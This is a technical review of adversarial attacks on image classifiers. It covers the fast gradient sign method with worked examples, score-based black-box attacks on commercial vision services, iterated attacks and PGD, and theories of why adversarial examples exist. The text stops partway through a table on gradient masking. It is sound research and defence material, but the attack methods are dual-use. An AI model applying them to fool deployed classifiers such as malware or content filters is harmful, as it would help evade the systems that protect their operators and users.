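# The fast gradient sign method and attacks on black-box classifiers that return confidence scores

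## Classifiers, confidence scores and the first adversarial examples

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Most research on adversarial examples has used image classifiers. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) reproduces two photographs of a bagel that look identical to a person, but a neural network labels one a bagel and the other a piano.

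*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which calculates, in a single step, a small change to a picture that can make a classifier mislabel it. The calculation needs the model's internal parameters, but many classifiers run on a company's servers, where a user can only send a picture and read the answer. If the answer includes a confidence score, which is the classifier's estimate of how likely its label is to be correct, an attacker can use the score to estimate the change that FGSM would calculate exactly.

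### From pixels to a label

An image reaches a classifier as a list of numbers, one for each pixel of a grey picture and three for each pixel of a colour one. A neural network passes the list through layers of weighted sums, with a simple nonlinear function between them, and ends with one raw number per class. These raw numbers are the logits. A logit can have any size and either sign, so a last function, the softmax, converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

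pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₖ))

Here zᵢ is the logit of class i and k is the number of classes. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) treats pᵢ as the probability that the input belongs to class i and takes the class with the largest pᵢ as the label. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the label is "cat".

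The ratio between two of these probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, so someone who sees all the probabilities can recover the logits up to an additive constant shared by all of them. The label gives far less information, since the score for "cat" can drop from 0.67 to 0.40 while the label stays the same.

The scores that real services return are very often not probabilities, as Li and colleagues caution. The scores from Google's Cloud Vision service did not even add up to one when Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) attacked it in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*. This hardly matters to an attacker, who mainly needs a score that changes when the input changes.

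The loss measures how badly the classifier does on an input. The usual choice for classification is the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gives the true class. It does not depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. If the picture above does show a cat, the loss is 0.41. If the probability of "cat" fell to 0.09, the loss would be 2.41. Anyone who can read the score for the true class can compute the loss, but an attacker also needs to know which changes to the picture would raise it, and can't tell this from a single score.

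### Two gradients of the same loss

A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number that might change. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, the numbers inside the model: the training program holds the images fixed and shifts the weights to bring the loss down. An attack holds the weights fixed and shifts the image to push the loss up. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in the lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, write the two problems almost identically, with θ for the weights, x for the image, y for its true class and δ for the change to the image:

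Training: choose θ to minimise loss(θ, x, y)

Attack: choose a small δ to maximise loss(θ, x + δ, y)

The slopes that the attacker wants are together called the input gradient. Each slope is the rate at which the loss changes as one input value changes. Backpropagation, which computes the gradient used in training, can also compute the input gradient.

Suppose a classifier with three inputs has weights (2, −3, 1) and no bias (a constant that many models add to the weighted sum), and it receives the input (0.5, 0.2, 0.1), whose true class is positive. The logit is 2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.5. With two classes the softmax reduces to the logistic function, 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)), so the positive class gets a probability of 0.6225 and the loss is 0.474. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is 0.6225 − 1 = −0.3775 times the inputs, or (−0.189, −0.076, −0.038). The gradient with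 respect to the input is the same factor times the weights, or (−0.755, 1.133, −0.378).

So the loss rises when the second input increases or either of the others decreases, and it is most sensitive to the second. In this small model, the input gradient is the weights multiplied by a constant. The relation is more complicated in a deep network, but the gradient still depends on the weights, so an attacker without the weights must obtain the gradient another way.

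### How large a change, and what counts as success

Without a limit on δ, the attack would be trivial, because the attacker could replace the bagel with a photograph of a piano. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change allowed. Most research on FGSM and methods derived from it measures the change by the max norm (L∞), which is the largest absolute value of any entry in δ. Every pixel value can therefore change by up to ε at the same time.

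An 8-bit image stores each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that values run from 0 to 1. With a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, an attacker may change a stored value of 120 (0.471 after scaling) to anything from 112 to 128. Goodfellow and colleagues justify the max norm by arguing that, because an 8-bit image discards all detail finer than 1/255 of the range, a sensible classifier should not react to a change in which every entry is smaller than that. Budgets in practice are often much larger than this. Ilyas and colleagues, for example, allow 0.05, or nearly 13 of the 255 steps.

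Researchers also use the L0 norm, which counts the altered pixels, and the L2 norm, which is the Euclidean length of the change. Carlini and Wagner, who built attacks for both of these and the max norm, concede that none of the three matches human perception perfectly. A max-norm budget is best treated as a convention that makes experiments comparable, and only as a rough guide to whether people would notice the change.

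An untargeted attack accepts any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce one class chosen in advance. If the classifier wrongly returns "pretzel", an untargeted attack has succeeded, but a targeted attack aiming for "piano" has failed. The success rate is the share of attempted images on which the attack reaches its aim within the budget. If a classifier is right only 80% of the time, an untargeted attack succeeds on one image in five without changing anything. Evaluations of black-box attacks therefore generally start from images that the model labels correctly, according to *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 such attacks.

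The number of queries also matters. A query means sending one input to the target model and reading the answer, and each one takes time, costs money or risks detection. Ilyas and colleagues report that in 2018 the image-recognition company Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per thousand predictions after the first 2,500, so an attack with a million queries would have cost about $2,400.

### Levels of access

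An attacker's options depend heavily on what information the attacker can read. A white-box attack assumes that the attacker has the model's parameters. This is a strong assumption, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, explains in its taxonomy of attacks that the main reason to study it is to test a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker doesn't have the parameters and can at most send inputs and read outputs, which differ greatly between services.

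| Access | What the attacker reads | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | Parameters, and so exact gradients | A worst-case test of a system's defences | NIST |
| All scores | A score for every class | Clarifai's two-class filter for indecent images, where one probability fixes the other | Ilyas and colleagues |
| Top scores only | Scores for the few likeliest classes | Google Cloud Vision | Ilyas and colleagues |
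| Label only | The predicted class, without a score | A face-recognition tool that returns "match" or "mismatch" | Suya and colleagues |
| No queries | Nothing before the final attempt | A malware author who cannot test files against the victim's filter | Suya and colleagues |

Attacks that use returned scores are called score-based, and attacks that use only the predicted class are called label-only or decision-based. Suya and colleagues consider a deployed commercial classifier most likely to return only its top scores, but they found just one attack in their survey designed for that setting. Much of the evidence on score-based attacks therefore assumes a service that returns more information than an attacker would usually get.

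The term "black-box" can also suggest that the attacker knows less than they do. In *Wild Patterns*, their history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) point out that anyone attacking an image classifier knows that its inputs are pixels and has a fair idea of what it was trained on, such as pictures of animals if it separates animal species. Even an attacker who receives only labels has this information.

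### The discoveries of 2013

Spam filters failed in this way before deep networks did. Biggio and Roli trace the research back to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed closely by Lowd and Meek, studied filters that add up a weight for each word in a message. A few well-chosen changes to the wording got spam past these filters and left the message readable. Such filters are linear, so an attacker who knows the weights can easily work out the best changes. It was less clear how to attack a classifier with a curved boundary between its classes.

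*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) gave a general attack method and applied it to support vector machines, which separate two classes by the boundary with the widest margin, and to neural networks with a single hidden layer. Both kinds of classifier compute one number for an input and label the input malicious if the number is positive. The attack lowers that number by gradient descent in small steps, and whenever the input goes beyond a set distance from the original, it moves the input back to the limit. It continues past the boundary towards a confident misclassification, because the defender could catch a barely misclassified input by shifting the threshold slightly.

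The first demonstration used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. The researchers trained a linear support vector machine on 100 images and altered a "3" until the machine classified it as a "7". They capped the total change at 5,000 grey levels, a little over six per pixel if spread evenly. The altered digit only weakly resembled a 7.

The more practical test used PDF malware. The classifiers counted structural keywords, and the attacker could only add keywords because removing one can break the file. Five to ten additions almost always got a malicious file past the linear classifier. Biggio and colleagues also tested an attacker without access to the model, who trained a substitute on 100 files labelled by the target and attacked the substitute instead. This attacker did only slightly worse.

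The small neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade because their output was almost flat far from the boundary. The gradient there was close to zero, so the descent stalled after a few steps. Biggio and colleagues then added a term that pulled the input towards known legitimate files, and the attack reached the boundary far more often. The vanishing gradient had hindered one method of attack without making the networks much safer, an early case of what researchers later named gradient masking.

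In the same year, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported a similar result, and NIST credits the two groups with independent discoveries. Szegedy and colleagues were studying how deep networks represent images, and they coined the name "adversarial examples". The networks they attacked included AlexNet, whose win in the 2012 ImageNet contest had set off the boom in deep learning. They chose a wrong class and looked for the smallest change to an image that would produce it, whereas Biggio and colleagues had fixed a distance and looked for the most confident error within it. In the examples they printed, AlexNet labelled every altered photograph an ostrich, though a person would struggle to see any difference from the originals.

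Finding the smallest such change directly is a hard problem, so they solved an easier one:

minimise c × (size of the change) + (loss for the chosen wrong class), with every pixel value between 0 and 1

The solver was box-constrained L-BFGS, a general optimisation method that uses successive gradients to estimate how the function curves. "Box-constrained" means that the pixel values must stay within set limits. The constant c determines how heavily the function penalises changes to the image. If c is too high, the solver barely alters the image and the label stays the same, while if c is too low, the label changes but the alteration is larger than necessary. The right value varies between images, so the attacker has to search for it.

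That search made the method slow. As Carlini and Wagner describe it, each trial value of c requires solving the optimisation problem again, which takes many steps, each with a new gradient. The whole search produces one adversarial example for one image. This slowness was acceptable for a demonstration, but it was a serious obstacle to training a network on adversarial examples as a defence, since training would need new ones continually as the weights changed. Goodfellow and colleagues give this as the reason such training was not practical at the time.

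The most puzzling result was that an altered image often caused errors in other networks too, including networks with a different design or different training images. In 2013 this property, now called transfer, was mainly a clue to why altered images cause errors. It later became the basis for a separate method of attack.

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in low-probability "pockets" of the input space, which random sampling around an image would hardly ever hit. According to Goodfellow and colleagues, explanations at the time blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, perhaps together with overfitting, in which a model learns the accidents of its training data along with the real pattern. On this view, a deep network is so flexible that its output can change sharply between the points where training has constrained it.

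The evidence already fitted this account poorly. If the errors came from quirks of one training set, a network trained on different images should have made different errors, but it often made the same ones. The errors also weren't limited to deep networks. Szegedy and colleagues had found adversarial examples for shallow softmax classifiers, whose logits are weighted sums of the pixels, and the linear classifier had been the easiest to evade in the PDF experiments.

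## The fast gradient sign method, 2014

The L-BFGS search of 2013 needed many gradients to produce one adversarial example. Goodfellow and colleagues reduced this to a single gradient by treating the loss as linear near the image. They also proposed that adversarial examples exist because neural networks behave almost linearly. Researchers still use the method, but the theory has met serious objections.

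### Deriving the step

The attacker wants the change δ that raises the loss the most, with no entry of δ larger than ε. In a deep network the loss depends on δ in a complicated way, and there is no quick exact solution. When δ is small, however, the input gradient gives a good approximation:

loss(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ loss(θ, x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Here gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to the i-th pixel value and n is the number of pixel values. The first term on the right does not depend on δ, so the attacker only has to maximise the sum that follows it.

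Because the max norm limits each entry of δ separately, the attacker can maximise each product gᵢδᵢ on its own. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is δᵢ = +ε, and if gᵢ is negative, it is δᵢ = −ε. Either way the product is ε|gᵢ|. If gᵢ is zero, the choice makes no difference to the sum, and the usual convention leaves that value alone. Put together, this is FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

Under the approximation, the loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. A pixel value with a tiny slope moves as far as one with a steep slope, because moving it less would not let any other value move further. An L2 limit would instead apply to all the changes combined, so the best step would be the gradient scaled to length ε.

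Some of the new values may fall outside the valid range from 0 to 1, so attack programs clip them, replacing anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. The clipped image is still the best one under the linear approximation, because each value has moved in the right direction as far as the valid range and the limit on the size of the change allow.

For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss as if the chosen class t were the true one, and steps downhill instead of uphill:

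x′ = x − ε · sign(gradient of loss(θ, x, t))

This is usually harder, because the step has to make one chosen class score higher than all the others. Goodfellow and colleagues tried a related single step on random noise, using a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 colour photographs in ten classes. They counted an attempt as a success if the network gave the chosen class a probability of at least 50%. The step succeeded every time for frogs and trucks but only 24.7% of the time for airplanes, and the average over the ten classes was 75.3%.

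### The three-input classifier under attack

The small classifier from the previous section gives the positive class, which is the true one, a logit of 0.5 and a probability of 0.622. With ε = 0.1, FGSM changes the input as follows.

| | First input | Second input | Third input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Slope of the loss | −0.755 | 1.133 | −0.378 |
| Sign of the slope | − | + | − |
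| New value | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Weight | 2 | −3 | 1 |
| Effect on the logit | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.1 |

The new logit is 2 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.0 = −0.1, so the probability of the positive class drops to 0.475 and the label changes to negative. The logit fell by 0.6, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights (0.1 × 6). Any budget above 0.5 / 6, or about 0.083, would have changed the label.

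The loss rises from 0.474 to 0.744, slightly more than the 0.701 that the linear approximation predicted, because the loss curves upwards. The error doesn't affect the choice of step here. The logit is a weighted sum of the inputs, and the loss always rises as the logit falls, so no other change within the budget raises the loss more. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that FGSM is exact for logistic regression.

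Other changes of the same size are less effective. If the attacker moved each input in proportion to its slope, with the input with the steepest slope moving by 0.1, the logit would fall by only 0.467 and the label would stay positive. If the attacker moved every input by 0.1 but chose each direction by coin toss, there would be eight possible sign patterns, and only the FGSM pattern would change the label.

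### Why tiny changes add up

With three inputs, the attacker had to move each one by a tenth of its range. The core of the 2014 argument is that an image has far more inputs. If a linear model has n weights with an average absolute value of m, FGSM shifts its output by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even though ε stays the same.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If the average absolute weight is 0.01 and ε is 0.007, changing each number by ε shifts the logit by only 0.00007 on average, but all the changes together shift it by 10.5. In a two-class model, that shift changes the odds by a factor of more than 30,000.

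Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect. If each pixel value goes up or down by 0.007 at random, about half of the changes raise the logit and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. When all the weights are equally large, the total shift is typically the shift from one pixel value times the square root of n, or 0.00007 × 388 = 0.027. It is also as likely to help the classifier as to harm it. To match the FGSM shift, the noise would have to be 388 times stronger, changing each value by 2.7 when the whole range is only 1.

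Goodfellow and colleagues call this "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary picture. A linear model responds more to a faint pattern that lines up with its weights than to much stronger patterns that don't. The pattern doesn't have to match the weights perfectly, which later mattered to attackers who could only estimate the signs.

### The experiments of 2014

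The best-known example is a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, an image classifier Google built that year, labelled it "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After an FGSM change with ε = 0.007, it labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though a person sees no difference. The attack was untargeted, meaning it did not aim for a particular wrong label.

Goodfellow and colleagues chose a change of 0.007 to match the smallest step in an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet converts the pixels. This change is too small to save in a standard 8-bit PNG file, according to *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018). The demonstration therefore fed unrounded numbers directly into the network, so someone who can only upload ordinary image files to an online service could not repeat it exactly.

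The other experiments measured error rates over whole test sets. Several used maxout networks, in which each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums.

| Test images | Classifier | ε | Error rate on FGSM images | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, only 3s and 7s | Logistic regression | 0.25 | 99% | Not given |
| MNIST | Shallow softmax classifier | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
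| MNIST | Maxout network | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| MNIST | Twelve maxout networks, averaged | 0.25 | 91.1% | Not given |
| MNIST | Shallow RBF network | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional maxout network | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The logistic regression model had an error rate of 1.6% on unaltered digits. The budget of 0.25 is about 64 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image, far larger than the budget for the panda, and the change is easy to see. Goodfellow and colleagues justify it by arguing that nearly every MNIST pixel is either ink or blank paper, so a classifier should be able to handle a shift of a quarter of the range, and that people can still read the digits. The CIFAR-10 budget isn't comparable with either of these because they rescaled those images before the attack.

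The maxout networks were almost certain of their wrong answers, so a system that rejected uncertain predictions would have accepted most of them. The RBF network also made many errors but had almost no confidence in them, because its units respond only to inputs close to a stored template. However, it was a poor classifier, with an average confidence of only 60.6% on ordinary digits, and deeper networks built along similar lines had high error even on the training images.

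### Training on FGSM examples

Unlike L-BFGS, FGSM was fast enough to supply new adversarial examples at every training step. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the ordinary loss and the adversarial loss equal weight:

½ loss(θ, x, y) + ½ loss(θ, x + ε · sign(g), y)

Adversarial training reduced a maxout network's error rate on digits perturbed with FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. On ordinary digits, the original network's error rate fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger version, with 1,600 units per layer instead of 240, overfitted slightly without adversarial training and had an error rate of 1.14%. With adversarial training, its error rate averaged 0.782% over five runs.

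A control experiment tested whether training on random noise would have worked as well. A network trained on digits with every pixel randomly shifted up or down by ε misclassified 86.2% of FGSM digits. Another, trained on digits with noise drawn uniformly from between −ε and ε, misclassified 90.4%. Neither did much better than a network with no special training. This fits the arithmetic above, since random noise rarely lines up with the network's gradient.

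In logistic regression, the worst change to an input moves the logit towards the wrong class by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With adversarial training, the model in the three-input example would train on a logit of −0.1 instead of 0.5, and it could reduce the damage by shrinking its weights. L1 weight decay also penalises the sum of the absolute weights, but its penalty never goes away, whereas the adversarial penalty fades once the model classifies an example correctly by a wide margin. In the maxout experiments, a weight-decay coefficient of just 0.0025 on the first layer left the network stuck at over 5% training error, while adversarial training with ε = 0.25 worked well.

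Adversarial training reduced the error rate on FGSM digits to 17.9%, but when the network did misclassify one, its average confidence was still 81.4%. The test used the same one-step attack as the training, and later attacks that repeat the step are stronger, so the result is weak evidence of resistance to attack in general.

### The case for linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of FGSM as evidence about the cause of adversarial examples. They derived the step by treating the loss as linear, and it worked on nearly every model they tried. The step should often have failed if deep networks were as highly curved as earlier explanations had assumed. They also had reason to expect this result, because engineers deliberately build networks from parts that are linear over large regions to make them easier to train. One such part is the rectified linear unit, which passes positive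 numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

Goodfellow and his colleagues then plotted the ten logits for one digit as they varied ε along the FGSM direction. The plotted lines were visibly made of straight pieces, and the wrong labels persisted over wide ranges of ε. This counts against the 2013 idea that adversarial examples sit in tiny pockets. In the linear account, almost any change will fool the classifier if it points roughly along the gradient and is large enough.

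The linear account also offers an explanation of why adversarial examples transfer between models. If different networks all learn something close to the same linear classifier, changing an input in the same direction should fool all of them, and they should make the same mistakes. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a deep maxout network and gave the altered digits to a shallow softmax classifier and an RBF network. When the softmax classifier and the maxout network were both wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The figure for the RBF network and the maxout network was 54.3%. The theory predicts the higher agreement with the softmax classifier, which is linear, though Goodfellow and colleagues accept that linearity does not explain every shared mistake.

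### Objections to the linear explanation

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, dispute the argument from dimension. They agree that the FGSM shift grows with the number of inputs, but argue that the logit it has to overcome grows too. If every input to the three-input classifier appeared twice, with the same weights, the shift would double from 0.6 to 1.2, but the original logit would also double, from 0.5 to 1.0. The budget needed to change the label would still be 0.083.

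They tested this by enlarging MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and training a linear support vector machine on each size. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. To make the classifier get 99% of the test digits wrong, the attack needed a change of L2 length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. This comes to about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so having fifty times as many inputs made the classifier hardly any easier to fool. The result is a strong objection to the claim that high dimension alone causes adversarial examples. It doesn't affect the derivation of FGSM or the finding that a well-aimed change does far more than random noise.

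Tanay and Griffin also built a linear classifier with no adversarial examples. Its images had random noise in the left half, while the right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear support vector machine learned to ignore the noise and give every pixel in the right half equal weight. Changing its answer required turning the right half grey and then the opposite colour, at which point a person would change their answer too.

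Their own explanation is that natural images fill only a thin slice of the space of possible images. A classifier must separate the classes within that slice, but the training data doesn't fix the angle at which its boundary crosses the slice. If the boundary tilts until it lies almost flat against the slice, accuracy barely drops, but every image is then close to the wrong side of the boundary. In their experiments with linear models, stronger regularisation (a penalty that favours simpler models) reduced the tilt.

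If the loss were linear within the perturbation budget, one FGSM step would be the best possible attack and repeating it would gain nothing. Later attacks that repeat the step do much better, which is a further objection to the linear explanation. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) conclude in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that curvature close to the image must matter as well.

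Recent measurements support one part of the 2014 account and count against another. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) took 100 CIFAR-10 test images and searched for the shortest change to each that would alter its label. They then repeatedly searched for the next shortest change at right angles to those already found, up to 50 directions. For a normally trained network, even the fiftieth change was hard to see. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly, including in random directions between the ones they had found. Adversarial examples therefore occupy broad regions rather than isolated pockets, as Goodfellow and colleagues had said.

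However, Paiton and colleagues also found that networks with more sharply curved boundaries were easier to attack, and that adversarial training made the boundaries flatter and more distant. If networks were vulnerable mainly because they are too linear, we would expect a successful defence to make them less linear. The evidence is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of the theory, but it isn't conclusive, because a flat boundary does not require a linear loss.

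### Non-robust features

The linear explanation describes how small changes to many pixels add up, but it does little to explain why a network would give weight to such faint patterns. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that these patterns occur in real images and help to predict the label, so training rewards a network for using them.

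"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if the number correlates with the true label, and robust if the correlation survives the worst change an attacker is allowed to make. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. The shape of an ear would probably be robust, while a faint texture that people can't see might be just as predictive but easy for an attacker to reverse.

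Their main experiment used training images with labels that look wrong. For each CIFAR-10 image, they picked a new class at random, changed the image slightly so that a standard network assigned it that class, and relabelled it to match. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat", though only an invisible change connected it to cats. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained normally.

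Visible features could have contributed slightly to this result, because a targeted change may also slightly strengthen them. A second version of the experiment guarded against this by giving every class one fixed new label, so that all dogs, for example, were labelled as cats. Anything the network learned from the visible shape of a dog would lead it to the wrong answer on the real test. The network still got 43.7% of that test right. This is strong evidence that adversarial changes can contain patterns that generalise to real images, at least for networks that learn from labels.

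The theory explains transfer without assuming that networks are linear. Two networks that learn from similar images will pick up similar faint patterns, so a change that reverses those patterns harms both. Ilyas and colleagues found that transferred attacks most often fooled the network designs that had learned most from the relabelled images. They don't claim to have found the only cause, and they cite adversarial examples that Preetum Nakkiran had built without using such patterns.

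Researchers disagree about how useful the patterns really are. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built CIFAR-10 training sets containing only robust or only non-robust features and tested them with four training methods. One method used labels, and the other three were self-supervised, which means that the network learns from the images alone, for example by filling in missing patches. With robust features, every method reached at least 79% of its accuracy with the original images. With non-robust features, the lowest figure was 31%, and only the method that used labels did well. Li, Wang and colleagues therefore regard non-robust features as shortcuts for one kind of training, not as real information about what a picture shows. This narrows the theory more than it refutes it, since attackers usually target classifiers that learn from labels.

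### Explanations proposed in 2025 and 2026

No explanation of adversarial examples is widely accepted, as Gorton and Lewis (2025) note in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They suggest one based on how networks store features. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions if the features' directions overlap, which is called superposition. Overlapping features interfere with one another, normally only slightly, but an attacker can activate many features a little at once so that their effects add up on the feature the attacker is targeting.

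They tested this in small artificial networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. The more features a network represented, the easier it was to attack, and adversarial training made networks represent fewer. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could only measure superposition indirectly and had no way to change it to test the effect on robustness. The evidence that superposition causes adversarial examples therefore comes only from the artificial networks.

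Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects this idea to non-robust features. The experiment used the same kind of small network, with 30 strong features standing in for robust ones and 70 weak features for non-robust ones. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features. However, the set-up made this likely, because the attack's budget was several times larger than the highest value a weak feature could take. The network also reconstructed its inputs rather than classifying them, so the result is better read as an illustration of how the two theories could fit together than as a test of either.

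Salvatore and colleagues propose a geometric explanation. For each class, they consider the set of all inputs that a network assigns to it with more than 90% confidence, including inputs that look like noise to a person. A CIFAR-10 image is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. They estimate that in a standard network, the set for a single class extends in about 3,060 of those dimensions, whereas real photographs of the class vary in only 10 to 20. A set with that many dimensions passes close to every image, so a small change to an image is enough to reach it.

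Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had sets with fewer dimensions, as the theory predicts. This is a correlation, and the estimates depend on the sampling method, which starts from random noise and moves each point only until the network becomes confident. Points that barely move stay spread out in nearly every direction, so the measured dimension partly reflects how close the set is to the starting points. Even the most robust networks had sets of about 250 dimensions by this measure, about 25 times the figure for real photographs.

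## Repeated steps and attacks on a copied model, 2016 to 2017

FGSM takes a single step and requires the target's gradient. In 2016 and 2017 researchers found ways around both limits. Attacks that repeated the step were much stronger and defeated networks that had seemed safe after training on FGSM examples. Other attacks ran FGSM on a copy of the target, so the attacker didn't need the target's parameters.

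### Many small steps

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, replaced the single step with several smaller ones and recalculated the gradient after each:

x₀ = x

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(gradient of loss(θ, xₜ, y)))

Here α is the size of each step, and the clip function keeps each pixel value within ε of its original value and within the valid range. On the scale from 0 to 255, Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1 and took ε + 4 or 1.25ε steps, whichever was smaller, which gives 20 steps when ε = 16. They named this the basic iterative method, and it is also known as iterated FGSM.

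Repeating the step doesn't help against the three-input classifier. The signs of its slopes never change, so ten steps of 0.01 end at the same point as one step of 0.1.

Taking repeated steps can help a lot when the loss is curved. Suppose that changing two pixel values by δ₁ and δ₂ raises the loss by 3δ₁ + δ₂ − 40δ₁δ₂, and that ε is 0.1. At the original image the slopes are 3 and 1, so FGSM increases both values by 0.1. By the linear approximation, the loss should rise by 0.4, but the last term cancels the increase and the loss stays the same.

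An attack with steps of 0.02 starts in the same direction. But after two steps, the slope for the second value has fallen from 1 to −0.6, so the attack starts to decrease that value. After nine steps it reaches δ₁ = 0.1 and δ₂ = −0.1, where the loss has risen by 0.6, the most the budget allows.

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reported the same pattern in Inception v3, a Google network that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. The network's error rate under FGSM stayed between 63% and 69% as ε rose from 2 to 32 on the 255-step scale. In a test on 1,000 images with ε = 16, the error rate was 65% under FGSM and 78% under the iterated version. An iterated attack that aimed for the class the network rated least likely caused errors on nearly every image.

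### Projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started the attack from a random point within the budget instead of from the original image:

x₀ = x + r, with each entry of r drawn at random from between −ε and ε

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(gradient of loss(θ, xₜ, y)))

The symbol Π stands for projection, which moves a point to the nearest permitted image. With a max-norm budget, projection is the same as clipping, so the update is the same as in iterated FGSM. The method is called projected gradient descent (PGD), although here it increases the loss. An attacker can also run it from several random starting points and keep the most damaging result.

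To test how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended in many different places, but the final losses for each image were very similar. They conjectured that no other attack based only on gradients would do much better, so a network that resisted PGD would resist all such attacks. They did not prove this, and they accept that rare points with a much higher loss might exist.

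They then used PGD for training. The training program searches for the weights that give the lowest loss on the worst permitted version of each image:

choose θ to minimise the average over the training images of [the maximum over permitted δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y)]

PGD approximately solves the inner problem. Training on CIFAR-10 used seven steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255, so each weight update needed seven extra gradient computations. The trained network correctly classified 87.3% of ordinary test images, 56.1% of FGSM images and 45.8% of images from a 20-step PGD attack. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated its accuracy under attack by about ten percentage points.

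The same method worked better on MNIST, where accuracy was 89.3% against 100-step PGD with 20 restarts and ε = 0.3. It also required larger networks, because small ones trained against PGD gave every image the same label. At these large values of ε, networks trained on FGSM examples had no resistance to PGD.

### How single-step training hides the gradient

Kurakin and colleagues had already seen this failure on ImageNet. Training Inception v3 on single-step examples aimed at the least likely class raised its accuracy on new examples of the same kind from 29.5% to 73.9% at ε = 16, close to its 77.6% on ordinary images. Against the iterated version of the attack, its accuracy was 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for a network without adversarial training.

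"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" describes an effect called label leaking, which was the reason for avoiding ordinary FGSM in training. A network trained on FGSM examples correctly classified 87.0% of new FGSM images but only 76.6% of unaltered ones. FGSM uses the true label to calculate its step, and the network had apparently learned to recognise the label from the pattern of the change.

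Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained why single-step training fails against stronger attacks. This training rewards a network for having a low loss on the images the single step produces. A network can achieve this by having a low loss on every image within the budget, which is real robustness. It can also do so through gradient masking, where the loss curves so sharply around each original image that the gradient there points in a useless direction, and a single step misses the damaging images that still exist nearby.

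To tell the two apart, they generated single-step examples on several networks and tested each network on the others' examples. A network should normally make the most errors on examples generated from its own gradient. The table gives error rates at a budget of 16/256, including for Inception-ResNet v2, a larger Google network.

| Network | Ordinary images | Examples made on itself | Examples made on other networks | Examples made on itself after a random step |
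|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary training | 22.0% | 69.6% | 35.1–43.8% | 80.0% |
| Inception v3, single-step training | 22.0% | 26.6% | 35.2–36.3% | 64.8% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ordinary training | 19.6% | 50.7% | 30.8–38.0% | 56.3% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, single-step training | 19.8% | 21.4% | 25.7–31.0% | 37.5% |

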